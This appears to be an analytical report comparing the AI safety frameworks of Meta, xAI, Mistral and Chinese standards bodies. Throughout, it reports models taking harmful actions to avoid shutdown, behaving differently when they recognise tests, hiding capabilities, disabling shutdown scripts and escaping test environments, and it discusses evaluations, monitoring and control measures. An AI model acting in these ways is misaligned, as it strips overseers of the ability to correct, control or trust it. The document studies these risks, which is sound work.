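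In the framework, Meta also promises to publish a "model spec" describing how its models should behave, including honesty, obedience to instructions, acceptance of shutdown and the absence of coercive power-seeking. It promises to test its models against the spec and publish the results. OpenAI has used the name "model spec" for a similar document since 2024. "Preparedness" is also OpenAI's term, and "scaling" appears in the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta's first framework used none of these words as labels. Meta could have picked them up from former employees of those labs or from the labs' websites.

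A new official, the Director of Alignment and Risk, carries out risk assessments, writes the preparedness reports and updates the framework. The director and the Chief AI Officer jointly assign each model's level. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, whose division builds the models. The framework describes the director's duties but doesn't name who holds the post.

### The Muse Spark reports

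Meta published three reports under the new framework between April and July 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* came out on 28 April, twenty days after the model's launch in the Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* followed in June and covers a version that runs several agents at once on hard problems. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* came out in July, when Meta also began selling outside developers access to the model.

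| Model | Chemical and biological, before safeguards | Cyber, before safeguards | Loss of control, before safeguards | All three, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating (June) | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

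Meta gave the high ratings because it could not rule out that a model without safeguards would contribute to a threat scenario. Meta's safeguards include refusals, detection of users who persist in misuse, and monitoring for suspicious patterns over time. In April the deployed system refused 98% of requests in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. The framework's example pass mark is 80%.

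The cyber rating followed the model's ability. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark on the first attempt, and version 1.1 solved 92.9%. But version 1.1 still did far worse than its rivals on realistic attacks, succeeding in 0.5% of attempts on one test, against 26% for GPT-5.5. Meta was therefore fairly cautious in refusing to rule out the high level.

On loss of control, Meta found that Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing worse at its main task. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that the model deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests. In the June report, Meta did not repeat the tests for most of the scenarios, arguing that a chat assistant without access to users' tools could not bring them about.

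In April, Muse Spark came close to the framework's example ceiling of 50% on one test, Agentic Misalignment. The test gives a model acting as an agent the chance to do harm, for example to avoid being shut down. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, compared with 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta published the ceiling on the day it launched Muse Spark, so it may well have known the score when it chose the number. It pointed out that its assistant did not yet work as this kind of agent. By July the rate had fallen to 1.1%.

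Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that can do this might behave well only during tests.

Meta followed up by searching Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs of suspicion that it was being tested. It found them in 17.6% of samples from public benchmarks but only 1.0% from Meta's own unpublished tests. The report's summary gives these figures as 19.8% and 2.0%. The model's training data may have included information about the public tests, or Meta's own tests may have seemed more realistic.

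The model's awareness of being tested was associated with a statistically significant change in behaviour in three evaluations, out of 20 according to the summary and ten according to the detailed analysis. In one, the right response was to say that the question could not be answered, which the model did 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% otherwise. Meta found no such awareness in its dangerous-capability tests and did not change its ratings. It acknowledged that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and that something else about the samples might explain the differences.

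Many of the tests came from the community described earlier. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed three of the biology tests. Meta also used the honesty test MASK, which xAI cites too, and stealth tests from Google DeepMind. Some of Meta's staff had helped create the tests they now used. Nathaniel Li, a contact for the June and July reports, was the lead author of WMDP, and Wang was a co-author. This is the clearest link between Meta's staff and its safety work, although WMDP measures knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, risks that Meta's first framework already covered.

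### Law and the Code Meta refused to sign

Meta was the most prominent American developer to reject the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The refusal should make Meta a good test of whether a company addresses the risk of losing control of AI without having signed the Code.

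Meta's wording is too close to the Code's for this test to work. Meta's framework defines loss of control as people losing, without a feasible way to regain it, the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems. The Code refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Meta also promises to update its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that "its adequacy or our adherence to it has been materially undermined". The Code has nearly the same clause. Meta's drafters had evidently seen either the Code or METR's example framework, which draws on the Code, and may have taken the language from either one.

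California's influence is just as visible, and Meta must comply with SB 53. Meta's new definition of a frontier model uses the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its whistleblower protocol will cover "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, which is almost the same wording SB 53 uses to protect disclosures. The law also requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and Meta now plans to give such summaries to "relevant authorities". SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, so Meta had a legal reason to write about loss of control regardless of who was on its staff.

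This explanation does not fully account for Meta's omission of manipulation. Manipulation is one of the Code's four mandatory risks, and Microsoft added both it and loss of control in February 2026, while Meta added only loss of control. Meta requires that a harm be immediate or irreversible, and leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes. Manipulation of public opinion usually builds up slowly, so it does not fit that requirement well. Meta wrote the requirement in 2025, before the new staff came, and it may be why Meta did not add manipulation despite the Code.

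Comparing Meta with Microsoft also helps show how much Meta's new staff contributed. Microsoft faced the same laws and added loss of control two months before Meta, without a comparable wave of hires, but wrote that it was still researching how to test for it. Meta had two stages of tests and example pass marks, and published results within weeks. The law is enough to explain why both companies added loss of control. Meta's greater detail is better evidence that staff with experience of such tests made a difference, though Meta was also about to launch a leading model of its own and so had more reason to test one.

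### A stronger model and a closed one

Muse Spark was a large advance for Meta. The company rebuilt its training methods over nine months and, according to Fortune (2026), claimed to match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta said it introduced the new framework because advanced models need an approach to safety that grows with them. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) adds that Meta now checks how models perform "when given greater autonomy".

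Capability clearly explains the change in the cyber rating between April and July. It is a weaker explanation for Meta adding loss of control to its framework, because the same announcement said that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose that risk. Meta must have been preparing for later models, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had done years before. The evaluation awareness and the harmful actions in agent tests were real faults in Meta's own model, but Meta released the framework before publishing either result. Its researchers may have seen early signs of these faults while drafting the framework, in which case the risk itself would explain more of the decision to add loss of control.

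The move away from open weights explains a different part of the framework. Meta had published the Llama weights since 2023, and in 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 he was writing about the risks of superintelligence, including that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Two days before its launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta would keep some of its largest models proprietary and release open versions of others. It also noted that Alibaba had recently kept its own best models closed. *Life After Llama* gave the commercial reason, that Meta was preparing to compete for business customers.

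"Do not release" is a sensible rule for a high-risk model if the company publishes its weights, because publishing them gives up most of the safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep its safeguards, so it has the option to "deploy with mitigations". The softer actions in the second framework therefore fit the change in Meta's business better than a change in anyone's beliefs about risk. The business change does not explain the new loss of control domain, since Meta thinks that risk is about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company.

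Meta partly reversed course in August 2026, when it released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted American open models to be the best in the world. Under the framework, Meta must assume that users of an open model will retrain it. The April report on Muse Spark had left out retraining attacks because outsiders did not have the model's weights.

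### What would separate hiring from the other causes

The hires, the laws and most of the work on the new model all came before the changes, so dates alone cannot show which of them was responsible, but the drafting history could. A draft section on loss of control from before June 2025 would show that Meta was already moving towards addressing that risk without the newcomers. If Yue's team wrote one before California passed its law that September, the law could not have prompted it. The Code is harder to exclude because it came out in the same month that Yue arrived, and only the drafters could say which they relied on.

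Dated test results would help to assess whether the risks themselves influenced Meta. If early versions of Muse Spark had recognised tests or evaded monitoring before anyone proposed the new domain, Meta could have been responding to that behaviour. If the proposal came first, it would seem more likely that the new staff already knew to run these tests.

Departures would be even more informative, and outsiders could observe the result. If Yue and her colleagues left while the laws stayed the same, Meta would still have to publish a framework and report to the authorities. The model spec, the tests of a model's tendencies and the second stage of loss-of-control testing depend more on conviction. If those shrank or disappeared after the team left, hiring would be the best explanation for them. If the next team kept developing them for stronger models, proponents of the inheritance view would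 have to explain why the concern no longer depended on the people who brought it.

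## Founders from the same labs, different priorities: xAI and Mistral

xAI and Mistral both had founders who came from OpenAI or DeepMind, whereas Meta's ties to the three labs came through hiring. If founders share their former colleagues' concerns, xAI and Mistral would presumably treat loss of control and automated AI research as serious risks.

xAI has named loss of control in every version of its framework, but has never treated automated AI research as a risk in its own right. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, calls the most extreme risks science fiction, and Mistral does not appear to have published a framework at all.

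### xAI's first draft

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not restrict any model that xAI was then building. It gave example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, with an X where the final figure would go. On the biology questions in WMDP the example was 65%, when GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. On the hacking puzzles in Cybench it was 30%, when the best model had scored 35%.

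The three labs' capability thresholds determine when a model needs more safeguards, whereas the limits in xAI's draft determined whether the safeguards were adequate. The model's score had to stay within the limit, so xAI presumably meant to test Grok with its refusals and filters switched on. A model with extensive knowledge of viruses could then pass by declining to answer.

The draft was more ambitious on loss of control than anything xAI has published since. It listed deception, power-seeking, "fitness maximization" (a tendency to spread AI systems like itself) and incorrigibility (resistance to being changed). xAI proposed to measure how much a model valued different outcomes, then check whether it preferred the ones that gave it power. The example limit for coercive power was a correlation below zero, meaning that the model should generally value an outcome less the more coercive power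 it gained. The limit for fitness was 0.5.

These measures come from the paper on AI values that xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks co-wrote. The inclusion of "fitness" is good evidence of this, because a team working alone would be unlikely to measure it.

xAI promised an updated version within three months. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported that the company missed the resulting deadline of 10 May. The new framework came out on 20 August.

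### Two pass marks and their critics

The August framework dropped the tests of power-seeking and corrigibility and set two thresholds a model had to meet before release. For misuse, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had developed the question set with SecureBio and also included harmless questions. The figure measures how often the finished product answers questions it should refuse, so outsiders can learn little from it about how much dangerous knowledge the model has.

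*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post from the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit also applied when users tried to get around the refusals. An attacker needs only one wording that works every time, and a fixed list of questions cannot show that no such wording exists. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries. But the post says that about a week after the framework came out, the model still complied with a plainly worded request about making a nerve agent, though it later stopped. The post suggests that xAI's list may have contained only questions that openly stated a wish to do harm.

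For loss of control, the pass mark was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states with what it appears to believe. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. In a separate, neutral conversation, someone asks the model whether living mammoths can be found there. If the two answers conflict, that counts as a lie. A false answer that matches the model's apparent belief does not.

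A limit of one half is generous, especially because evasions and refusals do not count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and evaded or had no real belief in the other 23%. It could have met the limit by replacing 14 percentage points of lies with evasions, without telling the truth any more often.

The post's main objection would also apply to a stricter limit. Models lie in MASK because someone has pressed them to support a false claim, which is a form of excessive obedience. Loss of control is more likely to come from a model with its own aims, which would have reason to behave honestly in tests so that its developer would release it. xAI acknowledged part of this problem in the framework, warning that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The post favours methods that still offer some protection if a model fools its testers, such as Google DeepMind's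 plans to limit and catch harmful actions by a misaligned model.

A defender of xAI could answer that a weak public limit is still better than none, because outsiders can see when a company exceeds it. The week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the limit with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI reported the figure itself, and argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that people would use it mainly for coding. The limit had no exception for coding models, but the framework did allow xAI to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed a risk that a benchmark had identified. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) rated the next model low-risk for both misuse and loss of control.

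### From California's definition to Europe's list

xAI (2025) wrote its December version to comply with California's SB 53. It kept both pass marks and most of the August wording. A footnote and a page number from the August file even ended up in the middle of a sentence about a biology test. The main change was to the definition of a catastrophe, where xAI replaced its own with the law's. xAI had used its figure of 100 deaths since the February draft, seven months before California passed SB 53, so it cannot have come from the finished law.

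The fourth version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. By then xAI had signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, but not the other two, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI (2026) takes its four main risks and its definition of loss of control from the Code, and credits the Code in footnotes for both the terms and the choice of risks.

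| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future ones only | Current ones | Current ones | Current ones, from training onwards |
| Main risks | Malicious use; loss of control | The same | The same, including SB 53's catastrophic risks | The Code's four |
| Size of a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The same | SB 53's definition | No figure |
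| Limit for misuse | Examples for six tests | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | The same | No figure |
| Limit for loss of control | Examples for lying, power, fitness and corrigibility | Under 1 in 2 dishonest on MASK | The same | No figure |
| Named safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thieves to guard against | Non-state groups | Non-state groups | Non-state groups | Also insiders and state-sponsored groups |

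When xAI followed the template in its June version, it listed more risks but dropped both pass marks and the names of the tests. It refers to "risk tiers" for each risk without saying what they are. The EU's AI Office may have details that the public does not, but the public document is now harder to check, because readers can no longer catch a release like Grok Code Fast 1 by comparing two published numbers.

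The new version is stronger on security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* had noted that xAI, unlike the three labs, stated no future security goals. xAI has now promised to maintain a goal that covers protection against state-sponsored theft, and to review it every year.

xAI has adopted the other items on the Code's list with different degrees of conviction. Manipulation is the only one of the four without a section on how xAI addresses it. On loss of control, xAI kept an earlier sentence calling the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

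xAI seems to have changed what it wrote about cyberattacks because models became more capable. Through 2025, it cited outside tests that had found its models less capable than a human professional, and it relied on ordinary refusals to prevent misuse. In June 2026, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters, monitoring and tests of models acting as agents. We would expect this change if the risks themselves lead developers to agree, although the Code would have required xAI to address cyberattacks anyway.

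### Truth-seeking as a form of safety

xAI also has its own idea of what would make AI safe. Its stated mission is to understand the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". When Musk launched the company in July 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

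The frameworks apply the idea more modestly. In the 2025 versions, xAI said it trained its models to be honest and instructed them not to deceive users. It was also exploring tools to help people sort through inaccurate or biased material. xAI saw an advantage in having Grok answer people publicly on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can point out a fault and xAI can respond quickly.

Honesty does have value for safety, because people can supervise a model more easily if it tells them truthfully what it has done and why. That makes xAI's choice of MASK more understandable, since the test measures whether a model will state what it believes. Meta's list of desired behaviour for its models also includes honesty.

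But knowing the truth, telling it and wanting what people want are separate things, and MASK tests only the second. A system could understand the world well and still pursue goals that harm people, and it might find people interesting without giving them any say in what happens. The AI Lab Watch post adds that developers don't know how to make an AI reliably curious any better than they know how to make it reliably honest. It argues that even a maximally curious AI would have a reason to take over, since that would let it pursue its curiosity more freely.

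Public scrutiny has limits as well. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks on X. People noticed at once, but the remarks were already public, and a model that hid its aims would be harder to catch. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, reported that safety researchers at the two labs criticised xAI for publishing no safety research. They evidently did not think Musk's past at OpenAI had given xAI the same standards.

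### Mistral's case

Mistral's leaders emphasize a different risk, the concentration of control over AI. In October 2026, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that this was the main risk because two or three companies could end up controlling a technology that produces much of the world's economic growth, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). His co-founder Guillaume Lample made a similar argument in December 2025, saying in *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals*, "We don't want AI to be controlled by only a couple of big labs."

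According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026), Mensch said in February 2026 that the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and he named ChatGPT and Grok as possible instruments of thought control. In May he told the French National Assembly that letting Anthropic's Mythos scan the French military's source code would create an "irreparable dependency", according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026).

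Mensch's concern about votes is close to harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. He disagrees with the three labs mainly about who would cause the harm. Their frameworks focus on people who misuse a model and on the model itself, while Mensch worries about the company that owns the model, a danger that a developer cannot easily test for.

He attributes the incidents of 2026 to faults in design and supervision, not to AI escaping human control. To him, AI is still software running on machines that their operators can disconnect. He accepts that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He wants companies to contain and monitor their agents, and Mistral supplies its customers with systems for doing so. He places most of the risk in how people use a model, which fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's,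 where the agents forced their own way out.

Open weights are central to Mistral's case. A customer that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, so no foreign supplier can cut off its access. Researchers can also examine and test the model without Mistral's permission. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* describes a security argument that Mistral added for its newest model, Mistral Large 4. Defenders often have to prove that a software flaw is real by exploiting it, and closed models may refuse to help. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the Cybench puzzles, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task.

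Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Mistral's Large 4 scored almost the same on Cybench, but the two companies interpreted their results differently. Meta would not rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards were applied, while Mistral presented its score as a reason to use the model.

Open weights also weaken Mensch's point about disconnecting AI, because each operator can switch off its own copy but nobody can switch off all of them. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, accepted this when the company released the weights, saying in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". Mistral partly intends this, since it also protects users from losing access. The trade is reasonable if the worst outcome is dependence on a few companies, but not if it is a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

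Mensch thinks his rivals' warnings serve their own interests. He has called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence" of some of them, and said that large companies have reasons to emphasise risks if doing so reduces competition. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Mensch answered "Don't pace". TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei* points out that a leading company can recommend caution more easily than one that is behind and is harmed by every month of delay.

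Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a loss of human power that was similarly permanent and severe. This is good evidence that the labs did not invent the fear to sell products or win favourable rules, though it does not show that the fear is justified. Mensch also has interests, since his company sells open models and independence from American suppliers, and is trying to catch up.

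### What Mistral signed and published

Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice. It missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, and METR still listed no framework from Mistral in December 2025.

By mid-2026 Mistral had published narrower safety documents, none of which serves as a safety framework. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to principles for keeping its models from contributing to child sexual abuse. The company also published model cards for individual models. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026), an outside analysis of one of these cards, concludes that the model's built-in protections are no substitute for controls added by the deploying company. In August, Mistral AI introduced Shieldstral, a small open model that other developers can use to detect harmful text and images, which fits its leaders' view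 that control belongs in the application.

Mistral released Large 4 in stages, opening a preview through its own service on 6 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 29 October. In between, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*, cybersecurity experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier, and reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes. That figure comes from Mistral's own tests, and users who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

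Stock also said that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, which Mistral had expected and was able to prevent. After similar behaviour on a far larger scale, OpenAI changed its safety rules and held back a model. Mistral seems to have treated its case as a routine engineering problem. Similar behaviour therefore did not lead the two companies to similar priorities, which counts against the view that the risks themselves lead developers to agree. The staged release is better evidence for that view, because it suggests that Mistral takes cyberattacks seriously even though it has no published framework requiring it to.

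Mistral does not appear to have published a framework with Large 4, or since the Commission's powers began on 2 August. It may have sent one to the AI Office privately, or it may consider itself exempt because it places Large 4 below the safety chapter's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not show how it classifies Large 4.

A rough calculation suggests that the model is near or above that line. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Large 4 has about 52 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 32 trillion tokens. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. If each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁵ in about a month. If the model is over the line, Mistral would need a framework for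 the regulator whatever its leaders think of loss of control. Mistral also promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and neither of the two possible reasons for its silence excuses it from that promise.

### Founders, jobs and selection

The founders' time at the three labs is a poor predictor of their companies' safety priorities. Neither company has followed the labs on automated AI research, where the three are most alike. The closest xAI came was to say it might publish the share of its code that its own models write. Having a framework also doesn't set one company apart from the other on every measure. Both received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

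Mistral may have inherited its priorities from Meta. Mensch's two co-founders came from the research organisation that Yann LeCun set up there. LeCun has called claims of existential risk nonsense and warned that they could become a pretext for rules that strengthen already powerful companies. Mensch now makes much the same arguments. His own disagreement with the three labs would not be very surprising either. If 70% of the researchers at Google DeepMind shared the labs' worries, we would expect three in ten of those who left not to share them.

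Another defence of the inheritance view is that founders are a biased sample of a lab's staff, since people who leave to start a rival may do so because they disagree with the lab. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on DeepMind, describes several such splits in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mounk. Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Both new companies kept the older lab's concern about safety and claimed that they would act on it better. Mistral did the opposite, and its stated mission, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, is to make advanced AI more accessible and easier to customise.

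Selection can explain why Anthropic's founders were more worried than the colleagues they left, and also why Mistral's were less worried. Because it fits either result, it does not predict much. It could be tested with evidence of the founders' views from before they left, such as a record of what Mensch thought about loss of control while he was at Google DeepMind. Such a record exists for Musk. Mallaby dates Musk's public fear of AI to 2012, when he first met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, three years before OpenAI existed.

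A narrower version of the inheritance view fits better. Priorities may pass mainly through people who work on safety, and last only as long as those people have influence. xAI had Hendrycks as an adviser, and its first draft relied heavily on his research. The most distinctive of the tests drawn from that research disappeared within six months, and by June 2026 xAI no longer named any of them. Meta's tests for loss of control followed the arrival of Summer Yue and her colleagues. Mistral's founders had no such background in safety work. Three cases are too few to establish the pattern, especially since the idea came from those same cases. It would look much weaker if Mistral published its own plan for loss of control without hiring people who work on safety and before a regulator required one.

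## Who sets safety priorities for Chinese developers

The leaders of xAI and Mistral have explained publicly what they fear from AI, but Chinese developers have published much less. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a count by Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that worked on the Shanghai tests, showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. To find out which dangers these companies are supposed to address, a reader has to start with documents from the state and industry bodies close to it.

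One reason is that a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has to satisfy a regulator before launch, so it explains its safety work to officials even if it tells no one else. Large developers also help write the national documents. A January 2026 draft guide from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine among its drafters. A company can put its views into such a document instead of publishing them itself, but outsiders cannot tell which parts it wrote.

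Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk by a member of Concordia's staff, describes Chinese policy as layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary measures. These are the main ones for AI safety:

| Document | Issued by | Force | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | The internet regulator and other ministries | Binding | Content, training data, users' rights |
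| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | The internet regulator, economic planner and industry ministry | Official policy | Improper actions by agents, "operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | TC260 | Guidance | A broad list, from biased data to loss of control |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024, restated in 2025) | An industry alliance and a state institute | Voluntary pledge | Testing, transparency, data and infrastructure security |
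| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A proposal to developers | Severe risks, with thresholds |

### The binding rules

The Interim Measures apply to companies that provide generative AI services to the public in mainland China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that some services need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before launch. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label what its AI generates. Regulators can also inspect the algorithms, the training data and the work of the people who label that data.

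These rules apply according to the service a company offers, not the abilities of its model. They would mostly not apply to a model that a company used only internally to speed up its own research, a danger that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all plan for.

Other official texts were slow to address severe risks. A plan for future technical standards mentioned them in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the first national standards on AI security still dealt with current harms when they were finished. *AI Safety in China #23* found that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no binding duties for developers.

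AI agents have begun to change this. Under the May 2026 guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and the user should have the final decision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a version of a Reuters report, reports that China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, expects it to be the world's first such standard.

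### The companies' pledges

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised the commitments with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety.

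Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, makes the best-known case that this brought the two countries' developers together. He compared the text with the Seoul commitments of seven months earlier, found the same kinds of promise, sometimes in identical language, and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese pledge. He also sees the pledge as part of a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea first so that it can claim Chinese roots for it. In 2023, for example, Beijing announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration.

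Singer gives two reasons to take the pledge seriously. First, the industry ministry backs it, and Chinese companies usually align their initiatives with government priorities. Second, the alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the pledge may also lead to regulation.

However, the Chinese pledge leaves out the central part of the Seoul text, the thresholds for intolerable risk, which require a company to decide in advance when it would stop. Singer thinks the government may have found such red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for AI. The two pledges otherwise agree on how a careful company should behave, though the Chinese one goes further on the security of data and critical infrastructure and adds a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

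CAICT and several partners, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a new version of the commitments in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), the new version added international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, and CAICT planned to follow up with disclosures and tests. AI Frontiers described the additions as marginal and noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. DeepSeek's absence is hard to interpret because it had signed the first version, and the binding rules apply to its public services either way.

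Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI afterwards. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and he does not think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest. He hoped that more would sign at the Paris summit in February 2025, but neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba did. AI Frontiers found later that year that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute counts a framework from Zhipu that METR does not, so at most one of the three has published what it promised.

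### TC260's framework, from 2024 to 2026

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its framework is the fullest official Chinese account of AI risks, and its three editions in three years show when each risk was added.

TC260 published the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, on 9 September 2024. Concordia described it as China's first such framework, with a substantial treatment of frontier risks (*AI Safety in China #17*). TC260 warned that AI could lower the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons. It also said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Reuters calls this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese framework of this kind (*How China is preparing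 for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The second edition, a year later, was more specific on both, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). TC260 now feared that extremist groups could use AI to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and recommended keeping such material out of the training data. It added that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence might precede loss of control. It wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers for extreme situations. It also discussed the dangers of open weights, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese treatment of the subject. Criminals could train malicious versions of an open model, and a flaw in the model could spread to everything that others build on it. TC260 proposed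 little more than better assessment of how such flaws spread.

In the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, TC260 moved loss of control from the future into the present. It lists behaviour that developers have already reported:

- A model breaks rules to finish a task, or takes permissions and resources without authorisation.
- It deceives its evaluators or hides what it can do, for instance by performing worse once it recognises a test.
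- It refuses to stop, and alters or disables the script that would shut it down.
- It escapes a test environment and breaks into real systems to improve its score.

TC260 also writes that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress exceed their ability to foresee and control it. This is the Chinese text closest to the three labs' concern about automated AI research. But TC260 sets no threshold like Anthropic's, which is a doubling in the pace of progress.

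AI agents and robots have their own categories for the first time. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that what an agent does online can now have physical consequences. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares the new rules for agents to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and its operator withdraws its credentials when it is taken out of service.

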